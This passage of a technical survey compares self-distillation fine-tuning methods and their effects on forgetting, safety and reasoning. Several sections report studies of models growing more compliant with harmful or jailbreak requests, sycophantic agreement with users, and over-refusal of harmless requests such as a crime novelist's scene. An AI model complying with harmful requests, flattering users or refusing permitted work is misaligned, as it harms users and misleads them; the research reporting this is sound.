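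However, terseness can't explain all of the results. After Llama 2 trained on the gold function calls, its win rate almost halved, but its safe responses fell by only 1.5 points. After Llama 3 trained on the same data, its win rate rose by 4.4 points, but its safe responses fell by 6.7 points. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) found that the harmless examples that weaken safety most tend to have long answers arranged as lists. If style is the cause, any style far from that of a refusal probably weakens safety, not just a terse one.

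In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that style matters. They rewrote 1,000 harmless instructions to ask for a list or a poem. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on one of these styles, it complied far more often with harmful requests in the same style. The increase was smaller when part of the training data had no such style. Adding a few refusal examples worked best when their harmful requests matched the style of the other training data. The prompts named the style, so these experiments do not directly test a model that has become terse without being asked.

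Fraser and colleagues came close to testing the idea behind S3FT. They had a Llama 3.2 1B model answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on its own answers. It gave far fewer harmful responses than after training on the datasets' answers, although it ended slightly less safe than it began. Both runs used the same questions and training procedure, so the datasets' answers must have caused most of the loss of safety. But those answers differ from the model's in both style and content, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The paper also describes the model as instruction-tuned but links to the version without instruction tuning, so it is unclear which was used. The version without instruction tuning would have had less safety training to lose.

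A better experiment would vary length and authorship independently by training the same model on short and long versions of its own answers and of another author's, all equally correct. People would then label the responses to harmful requests as refusals, real help or neither. If short answers did the same damage whoever wrote them, length would likely be the cause. A simpler test is to ask the damaged model to reply in full sentences. If its refusals return, the safety training is still there and the new style was masking it.

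### Faults that the judge does not look for

Training on a model's own answers preserves its bad habits along with its good ones. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers open by flattering the user, and that the judge checks only the final number. If flattery has nothing to do with correctness, 30% of the accepted answers will contain it too. More generally, the share of targets with some trait $T$ is

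$$P(T \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{P(\text{accepted} \mid T)}{P(\text{accepted})}\, P(T)$$

which equals $P(T)$ if the judge accepts answers with and without the trait equally often. With greedy decoding, a needless warning that would open 60% of sampled answers may open every target. Gold answers without the warning would have trained the habit away.

A judge that compares answers with the gold answer catches some of these faults. It should reject an answer that is wrong because the model agreed with a user's mistake, which is one form of sycophancy, and a needless refusal of a question that the gold answer addresses. It won't detect flattery around a correct answer, or social bias in details that the gold answer leaves open. It also can't correct needless refusals of questions outside the training set.

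In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each prompt from Qwen3-8B, which often complied with harmful requests, and kept a prompt only if a guard model found all five safe. Training on these answers changed the average rate of harmful responses and needless refusals from 19.6% to 21.3%, so the model became no safer. The training data contained almost none of the requests the model handled badly, because the filter rarely kept them. A prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time passes the filter with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, compared with 0.03% for a prompt it answers safely 20% of the time.

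### Using self-written answers to preserve safety

Rephrasing could not fix this, because it needs a safe reference answer and harmful requests usually come without one. Lee, Park and colleagues instead added an instruction saying that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. They kept the responses that Llama Guard accepted and removed the instruction before training. The same average fell to 4.5%. Harmful responses on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 35.1% to 9.1%, while needless refusals rose from 0.4% to 1.2% and reasoning scores improved slightly. Llama Guard was used both to filter the training data and to score the harmful responses, so any harmful responses it misses could make the results look better than they are. The method also depends on what the model has already learned about harm. After training, a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model still gave harmful responses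 to 74% of the requests in another benchmark, down from 82%. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) adapts the method to teach a model which requests to refuse within a single topic.

Fang and colleagues have the model invent safety-related requests and answer them, then add these examples to the ordinary fine-tuning data. The examples make up 10% of the training set. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over five new tasks, and includes two public safety datasets for comparison.

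| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Model's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

Using the models' own data reduced harm in all four cases and usually lowered accuracy on the new task by less than a point, though Mistral lost nine points on WinoGrande. A guard model flagged some of the raw answers as unsafe, usually fewer than 10%, and Fang and colleagues revised them. Keeping the revised answers worked better than dropping them, probably because they covered the requests that were hardest for the model.

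One flagged answer was an offer to help a crime novelist with a murder scene, and many people would consider that request reasonable. Turning such answers into refusals could make a model needlessly cautious, and the study's main measures, task accuracy and harmful responses, would not capture that.

### Targets from a cleaner prompt

A model may behave well on a plain prompt and badly when the prompt contains something distracting. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train the model to respond to the distracting prompt as it did to the plain one. For example, if a user asks a multiple-choice question and mentions a preference for a wrong option, they train the model to give the answer it generated without that remark. The prompts for generation and training differ deliberately, because the aim is to change how the model responds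 to such remarks.

The method reduced sycophancy in several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash without lowering scores on MMLU. To reduce jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues trained the model to answer disguised harmful requests with the refusals it gave when the same requests were stated plainly. The success rate of attacks on Gemini in one benchmark fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, and answered only 75.5% of them after the training.

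The benefit of using the model's own text was less consistent. Targets from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results on sycophancy in almost every case, but targets from the previous generation of models sometimes worked better on jailbreaks than the model's own. The method can't remove a fault that also appears under the plain prompt, and it could make a model consistently unsafe, so Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model already behaved safely.

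### Repeated rounds

Safety can also erode when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers, even if the first answers are safe. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had a model answer 20 harmful prompts with a harmless cue added, then trained it to give the same answers without the cue. The updated model wrote the answers for the next round. Qwen3 14B handled all 20 prompts safely at first, but after repeated rounds its compliance with other harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 97%. Its answers changed most in their first few tokens. Training on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not erode safety, but training on specially selected ones did.

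S3FT and rewrite-SDFT generate their targets once, so these results do not apply to them directly. However, the model also writes its rephrasings from a prompt with extra text that is missing in training. A developer who rebuilds the training set with each new version of a model should test the model's refusals after every round.

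## Generating targets once or throughout training

S3FT samples its targets from the base model before training begins. The targets are the model's own answers at the first update, but each update changes the model, and by the second epoch it might word many of them differently. On-policy methods have the model write new answers throughout training, which takes more computing time. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm outdated targets do.

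### Why stored targets might do harm

When a model samples fresh answers and trains on the correct ones, the average update is $\nabla_\theta \log a$, where $a$ is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. Once every answer is correct, $a$ is 1 and the average update is zero. Training on a stored target can still change the model at that point, because the SFT loss on a text reaches zero only when the model gives that exact text a probability of 1.

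In the earlier example, a model writes answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%. If both are correct and the stored target happens to be B, every pass over the training set makes B more probable, although the model has nothing left to learn. If the model instead writes a new answer before each pass, the updates cancel on average.

Fresh sampling doesn't change the ideal end point, though. With unlimited stored samples per question, SFT would lead to $q$, the closest distribution that contains only accepted answers. Sampling from $q$ and filtering the results gives $q$ again. The argument against stored targets therefore depends on practical limits, namely few samples per question, repeated passes and large updates.

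### Stored answers against fresh answers

*Retaining by Doing* tests this most directly. The researchers trained four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama 3 family (1 and 8 billion weights) and two from Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), each on 10,000 to 13,000 questions from one of three tasks: IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, which asks for an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the two other tasks, on competition mathematics and on two safety tests.

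Standard SFT trained each model on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In Self-SFT, each model wrote five answers per question before training and was then trained on all the correct ones. In GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, each model wrote five new answers per question during training.

Self-SFT still caused substantial forgetting. The two smaller models lost an average of 17.2 points across the three tasks, compared with 21.2 after standard SFT and about half a point after GRPO. The larger models showed the same pattern. Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced forgetting, but the models then learned less of the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two.

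The next table gives results for the larger models in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older and simpler form of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Method | IFEval: gain | IFEval: drop | MMLU: gain | MMLU: drop | Countdown: gain | Countdown: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Standard SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
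| Llama 8B | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Standard SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The losses from standard SFT are far larger than in most of the studies covered so far. They also extend to conversation. Llama 8B won 41.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons before training. After standard SFT on Countdown it won none, while after GRPO it won 42.0%. (The forgetting depends heavily on the settings: *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reran one of these comparisons with a lower learning rate and found almost none.)

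#### What protects the model in reinforcement learning

Besides taking its answers from a different source than SFT does, GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured as a KL divergence. It also compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers in its group, so training makes below-average answers less probable. The researchers removed each feature in turn.

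Without the KL penalty, GRPO produced much the same gains and drops, except when the Llama models were trained on IFEval. To test the effect of GRPO's comparison within groups, the researchers used REINFORCE, which doesn't make that comparison. With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE matches the 1–0 Reinforce method described earlier, apart from any KL penalty, so it is close to Self-SFT with new answers at every step. REINFORCE caused no forgetting in four of the six runs, and drops of 2.9 and 7.7 points in the two on IFEval.

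Models trained with REINFORCE also learned less than those trained with GRPO in every run, and a model that learns less would be expected to forget less. But that can't be the whole explanation. On MMLU, Llama 8B gained 8.6 points with REINFORCE and lost nothing, whereas with standard SFT it gained 11.1 and lost 38.5.

#### New answers once per epoch

Reinforcement learning alternates between writing answers and updating weights at every step. The researchers tested a schedule that takes less computation, Iterative-SFT, on the two Qwen models with IFEval and MMLU. At the start of each epoch, the current model answers the training questions and is then trained on its correct answers with ordinary SFT. They repeated this until accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of standard SFT. Iterative-SFT caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO.

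A further experiment used SFT on answers that a model had written during an earlier GRPO run. The gains were slightly smaller than with GRPO and the forgetting slightly greater. These answers were also stored data, so old text isn't harmful in itself. They came from successive versions of a model that was learning the task while staying close to its base, so their distribution probably resembled that of a good final model. Similarly, in the toy experiment in *RL's Razor*, SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between gains and forgetting.

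#### The two-mode simulation

To explain the results, the researchers simulated training with bell curves. One curve represents old abilities and holds three quarters of the probability, and another represents the new task. If the model is a single curve, it has to move away from the old curve to reach the new one. For the same amount of learning, this model's overlap with the old curve fell by 0.64 with the SFT objective and by 0.70 with the reinforcement learning objective, so it forgot slightly less with SFT.

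The order reversed when the simulated model started with two curves, one already near the old abilities and another some way from the new task. The SFT objective took probability from the old curve and reduced the overlap by 0.12. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost unchanged. However, the SFT run used a learning rate fifteen times as high, because it did not learn the task at the lower rate. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the second curve started farther from the new task.

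### Why S3FT appeared to forget less

Gupta and colleagues also generated their targets once, yet general ability fell by only 1.0 to 2.5 points. Their standard SFT baselines lost 2.7 to 5.8 points, while those in *Retaining by Doing* lost up to 38.5, so something other than the targets must account for much of the difference between the two papers' results.

The difference in retention tests is one likely cause. The S3FT tests were all multiple-choice, which can miss serious damage, while those in *Retaining by Doing* included safety tests and tasks that require the model to write a full answer in a specified format.

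The training setups also differ. For S3FT, Gupta and colleagues trained a small adapter on a seven-billion-weight model at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. *Retaining by Doing* used the same rate for its 1- and 1.5-billion-weight models and mentions no adapter. That rate is high if it trained all the weights. Gupta and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, which in some runs may have come before the worst of the forgetting. They generated the model's own answers by greedy decoding, so these answers were more probable under the base model than random samples.

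None of this explains why S3FT's targets roughly halved the loss, while Self-SFT reduced it by only about a fifth on the smaller models. The difference may come from the reference answers each study used for comparison. Those in *Retaining by Doing* came from a chat model, which for the Llama models belonged to the same family, and were probably closer in style to the trained model's own answers than the human-written solutions in GSM8K were. Replacing them with the model's own answers would therefore have changed less.

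A result from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closer to S3FT's mixture of targets. Its method, SDPO, uses a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt to grade the model's fresh attempts at programming problems. As a baseline, the researchers had that copy write solutions once, kept the successful ones and used them for SFT. The baseline learned much less than SDPO and forgot more. Adding successful solutions the model wrote without the extra information lowered accuracy further.

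### On-policy SDFT step by step

Iterative-SFT and reinforcement learning can train only on questions that the model sometimes answers correctly. On-policy SDFT, from Shenfeld and colleagues, instead uses information from the gold answer at every step. It uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher, which start with identical weights.

1. The student receives the question alone and writes one answer.
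2. The teacher receives the question and the gold answer, with an instruction to give a response of its own. It does not write anything. The software feeds it the student's answer and records the probabilities it gives to every possible next token at each position.
3. The software compares these with the student's probabilities at the same positions and changes the student's weights to bring the two closer.
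4. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's.

With $y^*$ as the gold answer, $\hat{y}$ as the student's answer and $\bar\theta$ as the teacher's weights, the loss for a question $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big) \right]$$

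Shenfeld and colleagues derive the method with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, but found that this one works better in practice.

In the muffin problem, suppose the student has written "Three quarters of 48 is" and gives the correct next token, "36", a probability of 60%. The teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives it 95%. The update raises the token's logit in proportion to the difference, 0.35, which is similar to the 0.40 of standard SFT. The methods differ more on style. If the gold answer has an equals sign where the student nearly always writes "is", standard SFT raises the equals sign's logit in proportion to a difference close to 1. In on-policy SDFT, the student writes "is" and the teacher probably also gives "is" a high probability, so the logits barely change.

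#### The teacher as a source of reward

The method has no judge. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, in its original form, it amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(\hat{y}) = \log P(\hat{y} \mid x, y^*) - \log P(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

An answer earns a positive reward if the gold answer makes it more probable. If the probability quadruples, for example, the reward is 1.39. The reward splits into a term for each token, so it can penalise a single wrong step in an otherwise good answer, which a judge that only accepts or rejects can't do.

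This works only if the teacher behaves like a slightly improved version of the student. On a tool-use dataset, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right call for 42% of requests without help and for 100% when its prompt included the gold answer. The perfect score alone is weak evidence, because the model could have copied the call. But Shenfeld and colleagues also read 50 of its answers and found the reasoning valid in every one.

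#### How closely the teacher follows

After each update, the teacher's weights become a moving average:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,\bar\theta + \alpha\,\theta$$

At $\alpha = 0.01$, the original weights' share of the average halves after about 69 steps. Training was stable with a teacher that never changed, but the results were worse because the teacher did not incorporate what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable, because random fluctuations in the student's probabilities fed back into its own targets.

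### What on-policy SDFT achieved

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and clinical reasoning. They compared on-policy SDFT with standard SFT and two methods meant to improve it. Re-invocation follows SFT with on-policy distillation from the base model on general prompts. DFT reweights the loss on gold answers to treat them more like samples from the model. "General" in the table is the average of six benchmarks.

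| Method | Chemistry | General | Tool use | General | Medicine | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Standard SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| SFT and re-invocation | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| On-policy SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

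The model trained with on-policy SDFT had the best score of the trained models in every column and lost at most one point of general ability relative to the base model. Over half of the damage from standard SFT on chemistry was on IFEval, where the score fell from 74.3 to 35.3, compared with 66.8 after on-policy SDFT. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for each method that did best on the new task, which may have caused more forgetting than necessary.

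They also trained one model on the three skills in succession. With standard SFT, each skill declined once training on the next began, but with on-policy SDFT the model kept the earlier skills while learning new ones.

The advantage depends on the model's size, because a small model makes poor use of a gold answer in its prompt. On chemistry, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned less from on-policy SDFT than from standard SFT. On-policy SDFT was 4 points ahead with 7 billion parameters and 7 points ahead with 14 billion.

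On-policy SDFT also worked for a reasoning model when the training data contained no reasoning. Standard SFT on the medical questions lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5% and cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. On-policy SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%, with an average of 4,180 tokens per response. However, training with a teacher that has the gold answer in its prompt can also remove a reasoning model's expressions of uncertainty.

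#### New facts

To test new knowledge, Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not know about, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, tested whether the model could use the facts in other contexts.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
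|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Standard SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The comparison with standard SFT is uneven because the teacher in on-policy SDFT had both the article and the answer in its prompt, while standard SFT used only the questions and answers. On-policy SDFT reached 75% with only the article in the prompt, and scored lower with only the answer. Standard SFT therefore learned the facts better when both methods had the same information.

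#### Traces of the teacher's prompt

The student sometimes picks up phrases that make sense only with the teacher's prompt, such as "Based on the text" or "Following the example". Rephrasings have the same fault, but a judge can reject a rephrasing before training begins. On-policy SDFT has no such filter, so Shenfeld and colleagues left the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss. This suppressed the phrases without lowering accuracy. They also found it hard to change a model's behaviour fundamentally with this method, such as making a model without a reasoning style write long chains of thought.

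### Whether the student has to write the text

In on-policy SDFT, unlike in rewrite-SDFT, the student writes the text, the text changes during training, and the target is a full set of probabilities instead of a single token. To separate the effects of these differences, Shenfeld and colleagues had the teacher write answers to the tool-use questions once, then trained on those answers either with ordinary SFT or with the teacher's full probabilities. Both methods did better than SFT with the gold answers, but worse than on-policy SDFT. This is evidence that fresh student-written text helps learning, but the comparison does not cover retention, and the tool-use test has only 97 questions.

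*Disentangling Self-Distillation* also covers retention, and its results are less favourable to student-written text. The researchers varied who writes the text, how fast the teacher follows the student and the direction of the KL divergence. Across five tasks, two models, three learning rates and two random seeds, this took 1,200 training runs. Two of the tasks contradict what a model has learned. One uses base-nine arithmetic, where 8 + 1 is 10, and the other rotates compass directions by 90 degrees.

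Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made little difference on the three ordinary tasks. On the two contradictory tasks, the models learned much more from the teacher's text, with almost no change in retention. A plausible reason is that a student that still calculates in base ten rarely writes anything that leads to a base-nine answer, so the teacher's corrections come too late. On every task, learning improved as the teacher followed the student more closely, up to a point that depended on the task and model, and then got worse.

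These results weaken the claim that a model must train on its own fresh answers to keep its abilities. They don't refute it, because the main comparisons used the highest learning rate at which no run lost more than five points of general ability, which left little room for differences in retention. Standard SFT still learned the most on the majority of tasks, and it forgot more than most self-distillation settings that learned the same amount.

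Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's theoretical analysis also suggests that the teacher is important. In their mixture model, the on-policy SDFT objective behaves much like that of reinforcement learning, except that its goal changes as the teacher changes.

### Gold-Conditioned Distillation

If the student's own text isn't essential, the slowest step of on-policy SDFT becomes optional. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* removes it in a method called Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD). The teacher again has the gold answer in its prompt and follows the student slowly, but both copies now read the gold answer itself, token by token, instead of an answer by the student:

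$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, y^*_{<t}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the gold answer. Neither copy generates any text. The teacher is prompted to repeat the correct response, so it usually gives the gold token a high probability, but it leaves some probability for alternatives such as "mass" where the gold answer has "weight". Standard SFT would push the probability of every alternative towards zero.

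At positions in the tool-use data where the teacher was unsure, the base model gave the gold token an average probability of 10%, and the teacher gave it 55%. After training, the model gave it 94% with standard SFT and 86% with GCD. The base model's five most likely tokens held 88% of the probability before training, 5% after standard SFT and 10% after GCD. GCD therefore preserved twice as much of this probability as SFT, but still only a small part of it.

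The table shows accuracy on the new task and the loss of general ability in percentage points. LiveNews contains questions about events from after the models' training data ends. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at most 1.5% of these questions correctly.

| New task and model | SFT | SDFT | GCD | Loss: SFT | Loss: SDFT | Loss: GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 3B | 60.8 | 55.7 | 66.3 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
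| Tool use, Qwen3 4B | 62.9 | 60.8 | 71.1 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Tool use, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 35.1 | 67.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Tool use, Qwen3 8B | 62.9 | 63.9 | 65.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| LiveNews, Qwen2.5 3B | 36.8 | 10.3 | 38.0 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| LiveNews, Qwen3 4B | 35.5 | 7.8 | 38.8 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| LiveNews, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 5.8 | 45.8 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

All four models learned tool use better with GCD than with standard SFT. Over five random seeds, GCD's lead was 5.6 and 6.4 points on the two smaller Qwen models and 0.9 on Llama, but each seed used the same 97 test questions. On three sets of science questions, the average difference between the two methods ranged from 0.5 points in favour of SFT to 1.2 in favour of GCD.

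Its retention was at most 1.4 points better than that of standard SFT, and slightly worse in one case. Softer targets on text the model didn't write seem to offer little protection against forgetting, which is some evidence that the text itself matters.

On-policy SDFT did far worse here than in its original paper. Model size explains part of this, since on-policy SDFT also trailed standard SFT on a 3B model in the original experiments. LiveNews is also a harder test of new facts, because the teacher's prompt contained only a short answer, not an article. The student's attempts were nearly always wrong, so the teacher had to correct text that had already gone wrong. Searching over learning rates on LiveNews helped only marginally.

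The Llama result on tool use is harder to explain. Accuracy fell from 52.6% before training to 35.1% after, while general ability did not change. The comparison used the same training settings for GCD and on-policy SDFT, and those settings may not have suited on-policy SDFT.

GCD also worked with a teacher that never changed. Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.9% on tool use, a difference of about one question, and from 38.0% to 34.3% on LiveNews. This teacher's target probabilities stay the same throughout training, so a developer could compute them once and store them. When the teacher was identical to the student, accuracy on tool use was zero.

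### Cost and requirements

The table compares the methods over two epochs on 1,000 questions. The figures are based on S3FT's acceptance rates on GSM8K and an assumed five answers per question for Iterative-SFT and GRPO.

| Method | When the model writes answers | Answers written | Judgements | Use of the gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCD | Never | 0 | 0 | Training text and teacher's prompt |
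| S3FT | Once, before training | 1,505 | 1,505 | Checking, rephrasing and last resort |
| Iterative-SFT | Before each epoch | 10,000 | 10,000 | Checking only |
| On-policy SDFT | At every step | 2,000 | 0 | Teacher's prompt |
| GRPO | At every step | 10,000 | 10,000 | Checking only |

The number of answers is a poor guide to how long they take to generate. S3FT and Iterative-SFT generate answers in large batches, using software built for speed. Methods that generate at every step have to pause training while the model generates, and must also load the new weights into the generation software. On-policy SDFT generates only one answer per question in each epoch, yet Shenfeld and colleagues report that it needed about 2.5 times as much computation as standard SFT and took four times as long. GCD adds only a reading pass by the teacher. An ordinary training step takes roughly as much computation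 as three such passes, so GCD should need well under twice the computation of ordinary training unless the teacher's prompt is very long.

The methods also suit different data. Iterative-SFT and GRPO use the gold answer only to check the model's answers, so the model learns nothing from a question it never solves. On-policy SDFT needs no judge, but the model must be large enough to learn from an example in its prompt. GCD is the only one of the five that needs neither a judge nor a model that can already produce useful answers.

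A developer who already uses S3FT could regenerate the targets between epochs. On GSM8K, this would require generating about 1,500 more answers per 1,000 questions each time, and somewhat fewer as the model improves and needs fewer rephrasings. The experiments with Iterative-SFT suggest that this would reduce forgetting, but they did not include rephrasings or gold answers. The developer would also need to check the judge more closely, because people could no longer inspect the whole training set in advance. If the judge accepted an error in one epoch, the model would train on it before writing the next answers, so the error could become more common.

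## Failures on long reasoning, new facts and hard tasks

Fine-tuning a model on targets it wrote itself can harm it even when every target is correct. The clearest case involves reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of trial and error before answering.

### Long reasoning

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, compared two training sets for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model wrote both sets itself, and each contained 800 correct answers. For the first set it saw only the questions, and for the second it also had a full solution in its prompt, so the second set is close to a set of rephrased reference answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent on four sets of competition problems.

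| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Own answers | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Fine-tuning the model on its own answers changed its scores little. The drop on AIME24 was about one of the 30 problems. Fine-tuning on answers written with access to the solution reduced the model's AIME24 score by more than half.

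To find out why, Kim and colleagues took 100 problems that the model solved in one to four of eight attempts and varied what it saw besides the question. They counted occurrences of ten words that usually signal doubt or a change of plan, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively".

| Added to the prompt | Correct | Tokens per answer | Hedging words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
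| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written from the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that can see the whole solution has no need to try out or check ideas, so it writes a short and confident answer. Training on such answers teaches it to write the same way when no solution is available, and it then has little chance to notice a mistake. One AIME24 problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that certain sums have the required values. After training with SDPO, the on-policy method described earlier, the model found that the digits in each column add up to 9 and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It had already derived that the top row must add up to 8, which leaves only 45 ways, but it never applied this condition.

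To test the effect of the hedging words directly, Kim and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO while making each of the ten words less probable wherever it appeared, even in correct answers. The answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. Losing these words, or the checks they introduce, therefore probably contributes to the drop in accuracy under SDPO.

Shorter answers did no harm in some other subjects. On chemistry questions, SDPO gave higher accuracy than GRPO with much shorter answers. The 2,400 chemistry questions were of only six types, and the test used the same six. By contrast, the mathematics training set had 14,000 varied problems, and the test problems were of kinds the model had not practised. Kim and colleagues suggest that expressing doubt and checking work matter more when problems are unfamiliar. When they used SDPO on 128 or fewer mathematics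 problems, scores on those problems rose quickly while answers became up to eight times shorter. But the smallest training sets hurt scores on AIME24 and MATH500 most, so a good score on the training task can hide this failure.

In S3FT, the risk comes from the rephrasings, and how serious it is probably depends on the gold answer. When the model saw only the written-up solution, without the reasoning behind it, its answers stayed nearly as long and as hesitant as before. Most solutions written by people also leave out that reasoning. Kim and colleagues didn't run SFT on answers the model wrote after seeing only the solution. In their SDPO runs, leaving the reasoning out of the teacher's prompt reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

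A developer can check for the problem before training by comparing the rephrasings with the model's unaided attempts at the same questions. If the rephrasings are much shorter and contain far fewer hedging words, the developer can remove the reasoning from the solution in the prompt or sample more unaided attempts. Asking the model to express its doubts isn't enough. When the prompt included this request, answers written from the full solution grew only to 3,098 tokens and 31.4 hedging words, and accuracy still fell after on-policy training. Shorter answers alone don't prove that something is wrong, since GRPO also shortened Qwen3-8B's answers in reasoning mode but left its accuracy largely stable.

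### New facts

A model can't sample a fact it doesn't know, so its own answers to questions about new facts are rarely usable for fine-tuning. A rephrased reference answer contains the new fact, but rephrasing can only make the words around that fact more familiar to the model.

*MixSD* reduces the unfamiliar wording further by building each target from two copies of the base model. One copy has the gold answer in its prompt and the other has only the question. Both read the same partly written answer $y_{<t}$, and the next token comes from the uninformed copy with probability $\lambda$ and from the informed copy otherwise:

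$$y_t \sim (1-\lambda)\, p(\cdot \mid x, y^*, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary rephrasing. For a question about an invented person's employer, the uninformed copy can supply words like "works for", but the employer's name has to come from the informed copy. If the uninformed copy supplies a wrong name, a rule rejects the answer and the procedure tries again. After ten failed retries, the procedure drops the question.

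The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on facts about 50 invented people, places and organisations. In the table, "recall" is the percentage of these facts the model could state after training, and "general" is its average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Targets | 1.7B: recall | 1.7B: general | 4B: recall | 4B: general | 8B: recall | 8B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
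| None (base model) | 0 | 56.5 | 0 | 82.6 | 0 | 72.2 |
| Gold answers | 99 | 14.3 | 100 | 43.2 | 100 | 46.1 |
| Rephrasings ($\lambda = 0$) | 96 | 8.6 | 99 | 76.4 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Mixed ($\lambda = 0.3$) | 100 | 39.9 | 94 | 74.3 | 99 | 70.0 |
| Mixed ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 97 | 40.3 | 89 | 77.5 | 97 | 72.4 |

On the two larger models, plain rephrasings prevented about four fifths of the loss of general ability. On the smallest model, they did worse than gold answers, and only mixing helped.

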